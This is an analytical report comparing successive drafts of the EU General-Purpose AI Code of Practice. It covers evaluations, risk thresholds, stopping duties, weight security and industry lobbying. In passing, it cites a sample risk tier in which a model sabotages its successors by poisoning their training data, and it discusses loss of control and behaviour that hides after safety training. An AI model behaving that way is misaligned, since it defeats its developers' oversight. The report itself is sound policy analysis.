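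The second exception is the weaker part of the text. A developer that finds no evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much weight to give that uncertainty, or what terms the developer has to offer evaluators. A developer could propose a low fee and strict secrecy, receive no suitable applications, and then release the model with a slightly larger safety margin. The AI Office would at least know that no external evaluator was used, since the Model Report has to justify the absence. The drafters' worry about a shortage of evaluators was reasonable in early 2025, but the exception has no end date, so it will still apply if the shortage ends.

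The definition of independence is also open to dispute. An evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but the glossary does not define how much of an evaluator's income can come from the developer's payments for testing before this counts as dependence.

After a model's release, the Code relies on researchers who test it on their own initiative. The second draft included a KPI for giving them access within 30 days of a formal request, but this was dropped along with the other KPIs. Measure 3.5 of the final text requires developers to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, or train on the researchers' tests without permission. They could normally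 delay publication of the findings for up to 60 days under the December draft and 30 days under the March draft. The final text allows 30 business days, or about six weeks. Models that count as similarly safe are also exempt from the access requirement.

### Models that resemble a safe one

The drafters had to define similarity because so much depended on it. Developers release many versions of the same model, and repeating every test on a slightly smaller or cheaper version would waste effort that could go into testing riskier ones.

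The second draft counted two models as similar if their architecture, training, data, computing power, capabilities, safeguards and several other features matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect "a very similar risk profile". The AI Office could settle doubtful cases. The definition was demanding, but it again relied on the opinion of most researchers, who had not been polled.

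The March draft defined two groups of models that faced lighter requirements. Measure II.4.2 let developers reuse earlier risk analysis for a "safely derived" model, one made directly from a safe original, for example by compressing or fine-tuning it. Its scores on general benchmarks could not exceed the original's by more than a negligible margin, and the developer could not have made changes that would foreseeably increase its capabilities or weaken its safeguards. The drafters kept this definition narrow because an overly broad one "would potentially open a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical comments. But Measure II.11.1 excused a wider group from external assessment. A model qualified if it was as safe as another model on the market, even if it was not derived from that model.

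The final text keeps only the wider of the two ideas. Under Appendix 2, a model qualifies for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks", and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. A new sentence lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. An older model can therefore serve as a reference without an assessment under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

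These criteria are easier to check than the opinion of most researchers, because benchmark scores are numbers and the developer has to justify the comparison in its Model Report. But they also allow scores to rise gradually without external evaluation, because Appendix 2 lets a successor that has completed the developer's own full assessment become the next reference model, even if no external evaluator has seen it. For example, outside evaluators might test a model that scores 40% on a relevant benchmark. The developer could then release ten successors, each scoring two points higher than the last, and argue each time that the increase is too small to add material risk. The tenth would score 60%, and no outsider would have had to evaluate any of the ten before release.

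The final text contains some protection. Developers must include a safety margin for uncertainty, and if a reference model turns out to be unsafe, they have six months to find another or carry out the work they skipped. An attentive AI Office could also notice the trend across ten Model Reports. A simpler safeguard would have been a one-sentence requirement to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders had evaluated.

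### When to test again

A model's risks can change after its first evaluation, as developers train it further or connect it to new tools and outsiders discover better ways of prompting it. The first draft addressed this by requiring continuous assessment, but the drafters soon described the word "continuous" as "generic".

The second draft replaced the earlier approach with assessments at fixed points. During training, developers would assess risks at milestones chosen in advance, for example at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods). At that interval, a hundredfold increase would include three to six checks. Developers would assess the model again before deployment, including deployment inside the company, and then at least every six months, or sooner after a serious incident or the discovery of a flaw in an earlier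 test.

The drafters removed the six-month cycle in March "to ensure the Code does not create unnecessary work". Measure II.8.7 instead required an updated Model Report when the developer had "reason to believe" that a material change had undermined its case for the model's safety. Developers had asked for duties triggered by changes instead of fixed dates, and testing an unchanged model twice a year may well reveal nothing new. But a company often needs a test to find out that something has changed. The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check than a six-month deadline, because they need the company's internal records to establish what it had reason to believe.

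The final text addresses this problem with two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2, developers run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points themselves, based on time, computing power, stage of development or the number of people with access, and describe them in their safety framework. If the results are concerning, they test more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment.

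The lighter evaluations "need not adhere to Appendix 3", so its rules on rigour, elicitation, qualified staff and outside evaluators do not apply to them. This makes frequent testing practical but false negatives more likely. For example, a quick test that allows one attempt per task could miss a danger that a full evaluation with several attempts would find.

The six-month cycle also partly returned. Measure 7.6 requires developers to update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, and Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment each time. The six-month update is not required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every risk. The first exception covers unchanged models, for which the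 December cycle seemed wasteful. The developer may still have to update the report if evaluation methods improve materially, which is one of the listed grounds for an update at any time.

The final text does not restore the mandatory assessment before internal deployment. It requires the full process before a developer places a model on the market, but the model may get only a lighter evaluation before the developer's own staff start using it. In their notes, the drafters gave no reason for this change. The change matters because a company's employees, and the AI agents working for them, often use a new model well before customers do.

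### The provisions side by side

The columns on demand and ease of checking compare the July 2025 version with the December 2024 draft, which was the first with detailed measures. A dash means the comparison starts in December.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Demand | Ease of checking | Drafters' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | Planned | 18 KPIs on evidence and re-testing | None | None | Lower | Lower | Gaming; for elicitation, hours were unsuitable and insufficient |
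| State of the art | Not clearly defined | What most AI safety researchers accept | Industry consensus or AI Office guidance | The forefront, "beyond best practice" | Higher | About the same | Requests for clearer terms |
| Rigour | Not clearly defined | Aim for peer-review standards | At least the level of an accepted paper | Validity and reproducibility | About the same | Lower | In March, that scientific standards were a suitable starting point |
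| Elicitation | – | Best-known techniques, with effort close to that of leading projects | Upper limit of ability, in proportion to the risk | State-of-the-art techniques that match likely misusers and expected use | Lower | Lower | Proportionality |
| Evaluators' qualifications | – | "Necessary qualifications" | Several members must meet one of three criteria | Similar criteria, as indications | Higher | Higher | To suit developers of all sizes |
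| Testing time | – | "Enough time" | 20 business days "could" indicate enough | 20 business days "is appropriate" for most risks | Higher | Higher | Concrete guidance |
| Evidence for the AI Office | – | Uncertainty and limitations | Explanation of each evaluation | Relevant results and at least five random samples | Higher | Higher | Independent interpretation of results |
| External evaluation before release | Sufficient independent expert testing | If the model may add risk or the developer lacks expertise | For all identified risks, unless the model is similar to a safe one | Model evaluations only, unless the model is similar or no evaluator is found | Slightly lower | Higher | Requests for clarity; shortage of evaluators |
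| Exemption for similar models | – | Close match in all main features | Narrow for internal analysis, wider for external assessment | One wide exemption | Lower | Higher | To avoid duplicate work |
| Re-testing after release | Continuous | At least every six months | After a material change | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Lower | Lower | To avoid unnecessary work |

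## November 2024 to July 2025: risk thresholds in the drafts of the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act does not specify what evaluation result, such as completing 42% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, would make a model too dangerous. The Code of Practice's drafters therefore had to decide who would set that limit and what would happen when a model reached it. Between December 2024 and July 2025, they made the duty to stop firmer but dropped the requirement that each company state in advance a level of risk it would not accept.

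The three later versions share the same basic procedure. A company divides a systemic risk into tiers and records them in its safety framework. It then estimates the risk from its model, compares the estimate with its criteria and decides whether to go ahead. The first draft described this procedure less clearly, and the drafters added several measures in December partly to "better clarify the role of risk tiers".

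### From an unacceptable tier to an unreached one

Measure 4.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to define at least one unacceptable tier for every risk they identified, with a KPI target of 100%. They could define tiers by what the model can do, by a harmful scenario, by expected harm or by the scale of use. A tier could be unacceptable without safeguards but acceptable with them, so reaching it didn't always rule out a release. Companies would use a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible. They chose the levels themselves but had to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on where to set the unacceptable level.

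In March, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put the tiers inside a broader category, "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Under Measure II.1.2, companies needed criteria for every identified risk, but an unacceptable tier only for the four types of risk on a mandatory list. They had to link each tier to a harmful outcome and explain how they would recognise an unacceptable risk that the tiers did not cover. For the four listed types, Measure II.4.1 also called for "best efforts" to express the risk in quantitative indicators that would show how close a model was to the next tier.

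The March draft included two sample tiers. In one, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. In the other, a model sabotaged its successors by poisoning their training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, welcomed the measure in its comment on the draft, *EU AI Act*, because it made release decisions more transparent.

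The drafters removed the common scale because it "contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define tiers in different ways. A tier based on a test score is hard to put on the same scale as one based on expected financial damage, but the words "where possible" had already allowed for such cases. By July, the drafters had themselves removed much of the flexibility. The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, requires companies to define tiers in terms of model capabilities. They may add other measures, such as risk estimates, but can no longer rely on expected harm alone.

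Measure 4.1 of the final text requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one "that has not been reached by the model". This weaker condition replaced the unacceptable tier. A company whose model has reached its third tier can comply by adding a fourth, without saying that it would refuse to release a model at that level. It must still describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method works. A good description would contain a limit, but the Code doesn't require one. For risks outside the mandatory list, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

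The final text also drops the call for best efforts at quantitative indicators. Under Measure 3.4, a risk estimate can be a range of probabilities and damages in euros, or just a word such as "moderate" or "critical". The July version is stricter in one respect. It explicitly requires a company to judge the model's overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately, which matters because several individually tolerable risks could together be unacceptable.

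### Two companies, two limits

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each have a model that completes 42% of the same 200 simulated cyberattacks. Company A has set tiers at 20%, 40% and 70%, and its limit is 40%, above which it has decided that its safeguards cannot keep the risk acceptable. Company B has set tiers at 30% and 60%, and its limit is 60%. Both add a safety margin of seven percentage points, so they compare 49% with their limits. Company A has to hold its model back, while company B can release an equally capable one.

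Both companies can comply with the final text, because their tiers are measurable and based on capabilities, and each company has at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. Company A might argue that above 40%, a small criminal group could shut down a hospital's network. Company B might argue that below 60%, attackers would still need an expert to finish the job. The Code does not define "acceptable", so it gives the AI Office no figure to use in challenging company B's threshold. The AI Office could still reject the company's reasoning, since following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

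Under the December draft, the companies could have chosen the same two limits unless the AI Office had issued guidance against them. A common scale would only have made the difference between the limits visible, and in this example it is already visible because both companies use the same tests. If company B used harder tests of its own, its 60% limit could be stricter than company A's 40%, and an outsider would have to run one model through both sets of tests to compare them.

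Company A could also raise its limit after the test. The December draft required companies to prepare a framework before the final training run. In the final Code, the deadlines depend on when the company notifies the Commission and when it releases the model, and companies can update their frameworks later. Company A could therefore see its score of 42%, raise its second tier from 40% to 50% and release the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the acceptance criteria as "predefined", which is normally true but would not be in this case. Company A would have to justify the new tier, explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office could see that company A had raised the limit just after the test, but the Code doesn't forbid this.

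The December draft required companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks. In March the drafters limited this duty to cases where publication is necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which they said would align the Code better with the Act. The final text keeps that condition and requires only a summary. The AI Office receives the full frameworks, so it can compare companies' limits, but researchers and customers may be unable to.

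There was a reasonable case for letting companies choose their own limits, because in 2025 nobody could say which score on which test made a cyberattack on a power grid likely. A single number in the Code might have been wrong or quickly out of date. That argument supports different limits during a trial period, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to leave its limit unstated.

### The risks that every company must assess

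The first draft listed six types of systemic risk. The second listed five that companies always had to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. In March the drafters removed discrimination, and the other four remain in the final text. (They also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control", which respondents had found clearer.)

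Discrimination moved to a list of other risks for "potential consideration". A company still had to assess it if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and the company could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it on a systemic scale. The drafters wrote that they had focused the mandatory list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other rules, such as the Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection regulation and its laws on digital platforms, dealt with them better.

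The legal part of this argument is fairly strong. The Act's definition of systemic risk contains the same condition, and a much weaker model can also reject job applicants because of their ethnicity. But recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers that need attention, and critics objected that a two-level list made such harms look optional.

The practical part is weaker. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, but may be unable to find or remove a bias that the model learned in training. The December draft had itself warned that one model could transfer discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems. Responding to the March draft, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that regulators set safety standards for a car engine instead of separately certifying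 every vehicle built with it. Marcus was defending the Code in general, but the comparison fits a bias that thousands of applications inherit.

Hugging Face had a different objection to the list. It thought the drafters had kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk.

In July the drafters partly restored the place of discrimination. Samwald and colleagues name fundamental rights as one of five broad types of risk, with non-discrimination among the examples that companies "will draw upon" when listing possible systemic risks. Each company must also describe this process in its Model Report. It can still stop there if it concludes that discrimination is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities. But it must fully assess the four listed risks for every model unless an earlier assessment still applies.

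The definition of manipulation changed too. The March draft included guidance that companies should treat the risk as present unless they could rule out "without reasonable doubt" that their model would enable certain manipulative techniques, which put the burden of proof on the company. The final definition covers attempts to distort beliefs as well as behaviour, but omits this guidance.

### When a company has to stop

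In the December draft, the main duty was to have a policy on stopping. Each company's framework would set out when the company would not continue to develop or deploy a model, how it could resume after such a decision, and how it would take a model out of use and fall back on another.

The March draft covered what a company had to do when a risk was unacceptable, but did not itself require the company to withhold or withdraw the model. Measure II.5.2 required "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk, and gave withholding the model as an example. For a model already on the market, the company could restrict, withdraw or recall it, or "otherwise address the systemic risks". A company could therefore keep selling a model while it worked on the problem, unless its own framework ruled that out.

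Under Measure 4.2 of the final text, companies "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. They then have to do three things before proceeding:

- withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, "as necessary"
- add safety or security measures
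- identify, analyse and judge the risks again

The March draft had required a second analysis and a second decision, but not a new search for risks. Adding that search is useful because a safeguard can create new problems. For example, training a model to avoid undesirable behaviour may make it harder to detect when the behaviour returns.

This is the firmest duty on risk thresholds in any of the four versions, though it depends on the company's own judgement of what is acceptable. The AI Office can easily check whether a company made that judgement and gave reasons for it, but will find it much harder to show that the judgement was wrong. The text is also inconsistent about internal use. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself. Read literally, this means staff should not use a model until the company has found its risks acceptable. But the full assessment, which includes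 that finding, is compulsory only before the model goes on the market.

The drafters also removed a duty that applied below the limit. The December draft called for companies to keep risk under the unacceptable level and mitigate it appropriately "below that". Under the March draft, companies had to consider whether an acceptable risk still warranted further measures. In the final text, safety measures only have to make the risk acceptable. Companies can therefore stop reducing risk at the limit, as the 1983 version of the reactor safety goals also allowed.

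The duty to stage releases became stronger in March and then weaker in July. The December draft only required companies to state in their frameworks "whether and how" they would stage a release, while the March draft required best efforts to proceed in stages, as necessary. The final text mentions staging only as an example of a safety measure. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because a company cannot recall the copies, and a trial with limited access may be its last chance to find a serious problem while it can still withdraw the model.

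### Safety margins and forecasts

A safety margin allows for the possibility that a model is more dangerous than its test results suggest. The December draft specified a "considerable" margin and the March draft a "sufficiently wide" one, expressed as a number where possible. The drafters explained in March that margins were still a developing practice. The final text requires an "appropriate" margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and the chance that people will get around its safeguards. The company must give details of the margin in its Model Report.

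None of the versions specifies a size, and in a close case the size decides the outcome. With 200 tasks, chance alone makes a score of 42% uncertain by about seven points in either direction:

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

Company B's seven-point margin therefore covers only this sampling error. If it added another 13 points for weak elicitation and later improvements, its total would be 62%, above its limit of 60%, and it would have to hold the model back. The AI Office could fairly object to a margin that covers only sampling error, but it would have more trouble deciding whether the margin should be 15 points or 20.

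Forecasting when its models will reach a risk tier gives a company time to build safeguards before they are needed. The December draft required companies to provide a best-effort timeline for every tier their models had not yet reached, along with the intermediate signs they expected to see. In March the drafters limited this requirement to tiers that depend on particular capabilities, because respondents had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The drafters also asked companies to compare their forecasts with past trends and refine them over time.

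The final text requires a company to forecast only when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have already reached. A company with five tiers whose models have reached the first would have given four timelines under the December 2024 draft, but now needs to give one. It must still explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it can use forecasts made jointly with other companies. Predictions about distant tiers are the least reliable, so dropping them matters little for most purposes, but it matters more for safeguards that take years to develop. The sample cyber tier in the March draft called for a level of security that the drafters noted did not yet exist.

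### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The first draft did not specify how well companies had to protect the weights. After requests for more concrete rules, the drafters chose level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, for the December draft. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The December draft also required specific measures, including encryption and frequent security reviews by an accredited third party.

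Some respondents found the list too prescriptive, so in March the drafters kept the level but turned the measures into illustrative examples. They also wrote that companies expecting attacks from state-level attackers "shall" aim for level 4, which the December draft had only encouraged.

Under the July text, companies now define their own "Security Goal", and the measures are binding again, although a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. The goal must cover at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the external threats as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This is close to RAND's description of the attackers that level 3 should stop, so the minimum changed less than the removal of RAND's name suggests.

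Three other changes did weaken the protection. The final text no longer mentions level 4, so each company decides whether to expect attacks by states. It exempts a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it. And it calls for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. That makes it harder to check whether a company has met the goal, since it can have every listed measure in place and still be easy to break into.

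### Thresholds in the four versions

The table compares the July 2025 text with the December 2024 draft, and a dash means the comparison starts in December. The first eight provisions became weaker or vaguer in at least one respect, while the last three became firmer or easier to check. The drafters referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement on the final text, which is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

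| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Demand | Ease of checking | Drafters' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | Role of tiers unclear | An unacceptable tier for every identified risk | An unacceptable tier for the four listed risks | At least one tier that the model has not reached | Lower | Lower | In March, that tiers may not suit every risk |
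| Scale of the tiers | – | Comparable across companies "where possible" | Measurable, in any of several units | Measurable and based on capabilities | About the same | Higher within a company, lower between companies | In March, flexibility |
| Risks always assessed | Six types | Five, including illegal discrimination | Four | Four | Lower | About the same | Focus on high-impact capabilities; other laws |
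| Risk below the limit | – | Mitigate appropriately | Consider further measures | No separate duty | Lower | Nothing left to check | None given |
| Staged release | – | State whether and how | Best efforts, as necessary | An example of a safety measure | Lower | Lower | None given |
| Forecasts | – | Every tier not yet reached | Tiers that depend on capabilities | The next tier | Lower | About the same | In March, that outcomes are harder to predict |
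| Publication of limits | – | Redacted framework | Framework, where necessary | Summary, where necessary | Lower | Lower | Alignment with the Act |
| Security of weights | No level specified | RAND level 3 | At least level 3, or level 4 against states | Own goal, covering at least insiders and skilled non-state attackers | Slightly lower | Lower | In March, that the measures were too prescriptive |
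| Safety margin | – | "Considerable" | "Sufficiently wide", as a number where possible | "Appropriate", with details in the Model Report | About the same | Slightly higher | In March, that practice was still developing |
| Decision to stop | A decision process | Conditions written into the framework | "Appropriate steps", such as withholding the model | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Higher | Higher | In March, a simpler process |
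| Re-assessment after mitigation | – | Any necessary assessments | New analysis and decision | New identification, analysis and decision | Higher | Higher | None given |

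## Who asked for changes, and how far influence on a draft can be measured

Most of the Code of Practice's provisions on risk thresholds became weaker or vaguer between December 2024 and July 2025, and campaign groups blamed lobbying by large technology companies. Political scientists have studied similar complaints about American regulations for decades, because they can compare many proposed and final rules with the public comments that came in between. They have found that businesses take part far more than anyone else and that rules often move in their favour, but it has been much harder to show that their participation causes the changes.

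### Counting changes across many rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. But these rules attracted little public attention, at about 42 comments each, so the findings may not apply to widely publicised rules.

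*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) covers 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat manufacturing and coke ovens. Before it proposed a rule, the EPA recorded an average of 170 contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. About half of the industry contacts concerned information the agency had requested. Industry then sent 81% of the formal comments. Public interest groups sent 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Law students read the EPA's explanations of the final rules and coded each change as weakening or strengthening the rule. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule and the EPA made changes in response to 13. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule.

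Industry sent 81% of the comments, so an agency that accepted requests from both sides at the same rate could have produced much the same result as the 83% figure. The EPA's explanations generally didn't name the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change came from industry. They could not tell large changes from trivial ones, and their coders often disagreed about which changes favoured public interest groups. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments, but it also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, which presumably were not asking for weaker rules. A more controversial rule attracts more comments from everyone, and this alone can produce such a correlation.

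Wagner and colleagues report averages of 84 informal contacts per rule for industry and 0.7 for public interest groups, a ratio of about 120, but they write that industry had at least 170 times as many. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, repeats this as 170 times as many meetings, though many of the contacts were letters or phone calls.

The imbalance is still enormous, and Pierce explains it with a hypothetical rule that would bring 300 million people $3 billion in benefits and cost ten companies $1 billion. Each person has $10 at stake, too little to justify reading the proposal, while each company has $100 million at stake and can easily afford lawyers and engineers. Courts add to the imbalance by always letting a company challenge a rule that costs it money but often turning away people who would benefit from a stricter one. The cities that challenged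 Europe's diesel multiplier had the same problem.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a later stage, when the White House reviews a rule just before it becomes final. They used plagiarism software to compare the text an agency sent to the White House with the text the agency then published. Outside groups lobbied the White House on 126 of the 1,526 rules it reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Among the 119 lobbied rules with usable data, the median change was 11% of the text. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with 2.3 points more.

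Meetings attended only by public interest groups had no statistically significant association with change. The estimate for those meetings, 5.0 points, was larger than the estimate for industry meetings but much less certain, with a 95% range from about −1.4 to 11.4. The study therefore doesn't show that a meeting with a public interest group had less effect than one with industry.

Plagiarism software also can't distinguish a stricter rule from a laxer one. Haeder and Yackee scored the importance of each change and got similar results, but they left the direction of the changes to later research and warned that the association might not be causal. In one example they give where the direction is clear, a group asked the White House to delay a rule's effective date for a common asthma drug, no public interest group lobbied, and the final rule allowed an extra year. They treat even this as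 only suggestive evidence.

### Comparing drafts by machine

Researchers have since automated more of the comparison. Earlier large-scale studies treated shared wording between a comment and a rule as a sign of influence, according to *Tracing Influence at Scale* (2023), which introduced a model for matching comments with the agency's replies.

*DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 cases, each consisting of a comment and the proposed and final versions of a provision. In 13.8% of them, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the concern in its own words, and in 35.4% it rejected the suggestion. In the rest, the comment and the provision shared only a topic. A human annotator confirmed 80% of the cases of borrowed phrasing. Borrowing was more common in newly added provisions (26.0%) than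 in amended ones (10.8%).

If a revised draft repeats unusual phrasing from a comment, that is good evidence the words came from the comment, since two people seldom write the same unusual sentence independently. But the agency may have already decided on the change and just liked the commenter's wording.

An agency's citations of comments are weaker evidence of influence. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text, according to *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026). An agency must answer major criticisms whether or not it accepts them, so a count of citations mostly measures how thoroughly it replied.

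*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) examines the preferences of companies and other non-state groups, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at how public comments bring evidence to regulators. To measure influence, a researcher also has to know what the drafters would have written without those groups.

*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019), a review of this research, describes a study of 36 transport rules in which business took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules but did not dominate. State and local officials also commented, which may have given the agency a wider range of information.

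### Who took part in drafting the Code

The Code of Practice is a single case, so statistics of this kind can't settle who influenced it. The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs partly for their independence, including having no financial interests in the outcome. These chairs ran four working groups with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 427 submissions to a consultation that closed in September 2024, before there was a draft, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. These totals don't show how many submissions came from companies or what they asked for.

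The chairs also met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament, and led separate workshops for model providers. The workshops made practical sense because providers know how their own testing works and the Code would be of little use if none of them signed it. But the workshops also gave companies an extra chance to argue their case.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation claiming that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the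 US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the Code. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting procedures, called them flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

Two more accusations followed in June. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

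In March, before these accusations appeared, the chairs had described themselves as independent and said they tried to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". Some civil society groups praised it as inclusive but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). An expert with no financial interest can still hear one side's arguments more often and in more detail than the other's, so the chairs' independence doesn't refute the complaint about access.

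### What industry and civil society wanted

The March 2025 draft drew objections from both directions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft". It pointed to the narrower range of risks and to whistleblower protections that seemed reduced. But it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from external assessment, although the drafters had tightened that duty less than the wording suggested. WITNESS, a human rights group, said the changes to transparency and risk assessment undermined fundamental rights.

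The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, argued that drafts should be compared only with the AI Act, not with each other, and that the third draft still went beyond the Act. The opposite complaint, that the draft had been weakened, takes the first draft as its baseline. Both can be right, since a draft can be much weaker than the first one and still ask for more than the Act requires.

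*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed detailed amendments. It asked the drafters to make external assessment optional, because the Act allows internal or external testing and there were few qualified assessors. It also objected to requiring evaluators to have credentials such as a PhD, because there was no agreed standard for judging an evaluator's ability and a fixed profile would exclude useful people. Its other requests included testing models only in languages the provider claims to support and dropping the duty to report near misses.

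Hugging Face had a different concern from the largest developers. It considered cyber offence the only one of the four mandatory risks concrete enough to measure and reduce. For the other three, it argued, there was no scientific consensus on what counts as proper testing, so small and open developers could not prove they had done enough. It also disputed the drafters' expectation that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, because smaller teams were building increasingly capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that estimate and thought compliance would cost little compared with training a model covered by the rules.

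### Seven requests and what became of them

The table compares requests and complaints about the March 2025 draft with the final text of July. "Partly granted" means the text changed in the requested direction, but by less than the group wanted.

| Request or complaint | Made by | Final text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping commitments | *Key Considerations* | 10 safety commitments instead of 16 | Granted |
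| Make external assessment optional | *Key Considerations* | Still required, but limited to model evaluations and with exceptions | Partly granted |
| Drop the required credentials for evaluators | *Key Considerations* | A similar list, as indications | Partly granted |
| Put less emphasis on deep access for external evaluators | *Key Considerations* | Deep access only "as appropriate", though with gradients added | Partly granted |
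| The range of risks is too narrow | Ada Lovelace Institute | Discrimination still not mandatory, but fundamental rights among five broad types of risk | Partly granted |
| Take manipulation off the mandatory list | *Key Considerations*, Hugging Face | Still on the list | Refused |
| Take chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, off the list | Hugging Face | Still on the list | Refused |

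Some of these scores are debatable. A company that wanted external assessment to be voluntary could say that the drafters rejected its request, because they kept the duty. A campaigner could reply that the drafters narrowed the duty after industry complained. The seven items are also a selection, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for either side.

### Why a match does not prove influence

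The one granted request is weak evidence of successful lobbying, because the chairs would probably have merged some commitments anyway. They had already written in March that they were streamlining the Code and would improve it further in the last round.

It is also unclear whether the request on external assessment influenced the final text. *Key Considerations* proposed that the Code should encourage external assessment when a model adds risk compared with existing ones and the developer lacks expertise but can find a qualified assessor. The December draft had already used versions of all three conditions to decide when external assessment was compulsory. The exceptions in the final text resemble the industry paper's proposal, but the drafters could have taken them from their own earlier work.

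Suppose drafters receive 100 requests for changes and would have made 60 of them without being asked. Lobbying persuades them to make another 20. The final text then matches 80 of the requests, but lobbying caused only a quarter of those matches.

Drafters can also reach the same conclusion as industry on their own, for the same reasons. The drafters worried about a shortage of qualified assessors, a concern also raised in the industry paper, and anyone who looked at the market in early 2025 might have shared it. Legal limits can also explain a change. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code is supposed to help companies meet their existing obligations without creating new ones. A drafter who removed a measure because it created a new obligation would have done what industry wanted even if industry had said nothing.

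Lobbying groups' success rates will also overstate their influence if they concentrate on changes that are already likely. Judge-Lord suggests in *Policy Influence* that groups may decide whether to organise public pressure campaigns based on whether they expect to succeed. Haeder and Yackee adjusted for the kinds of rules that attract lobbying, but a statistical adjustment can only account for differences that researchers have recorded.

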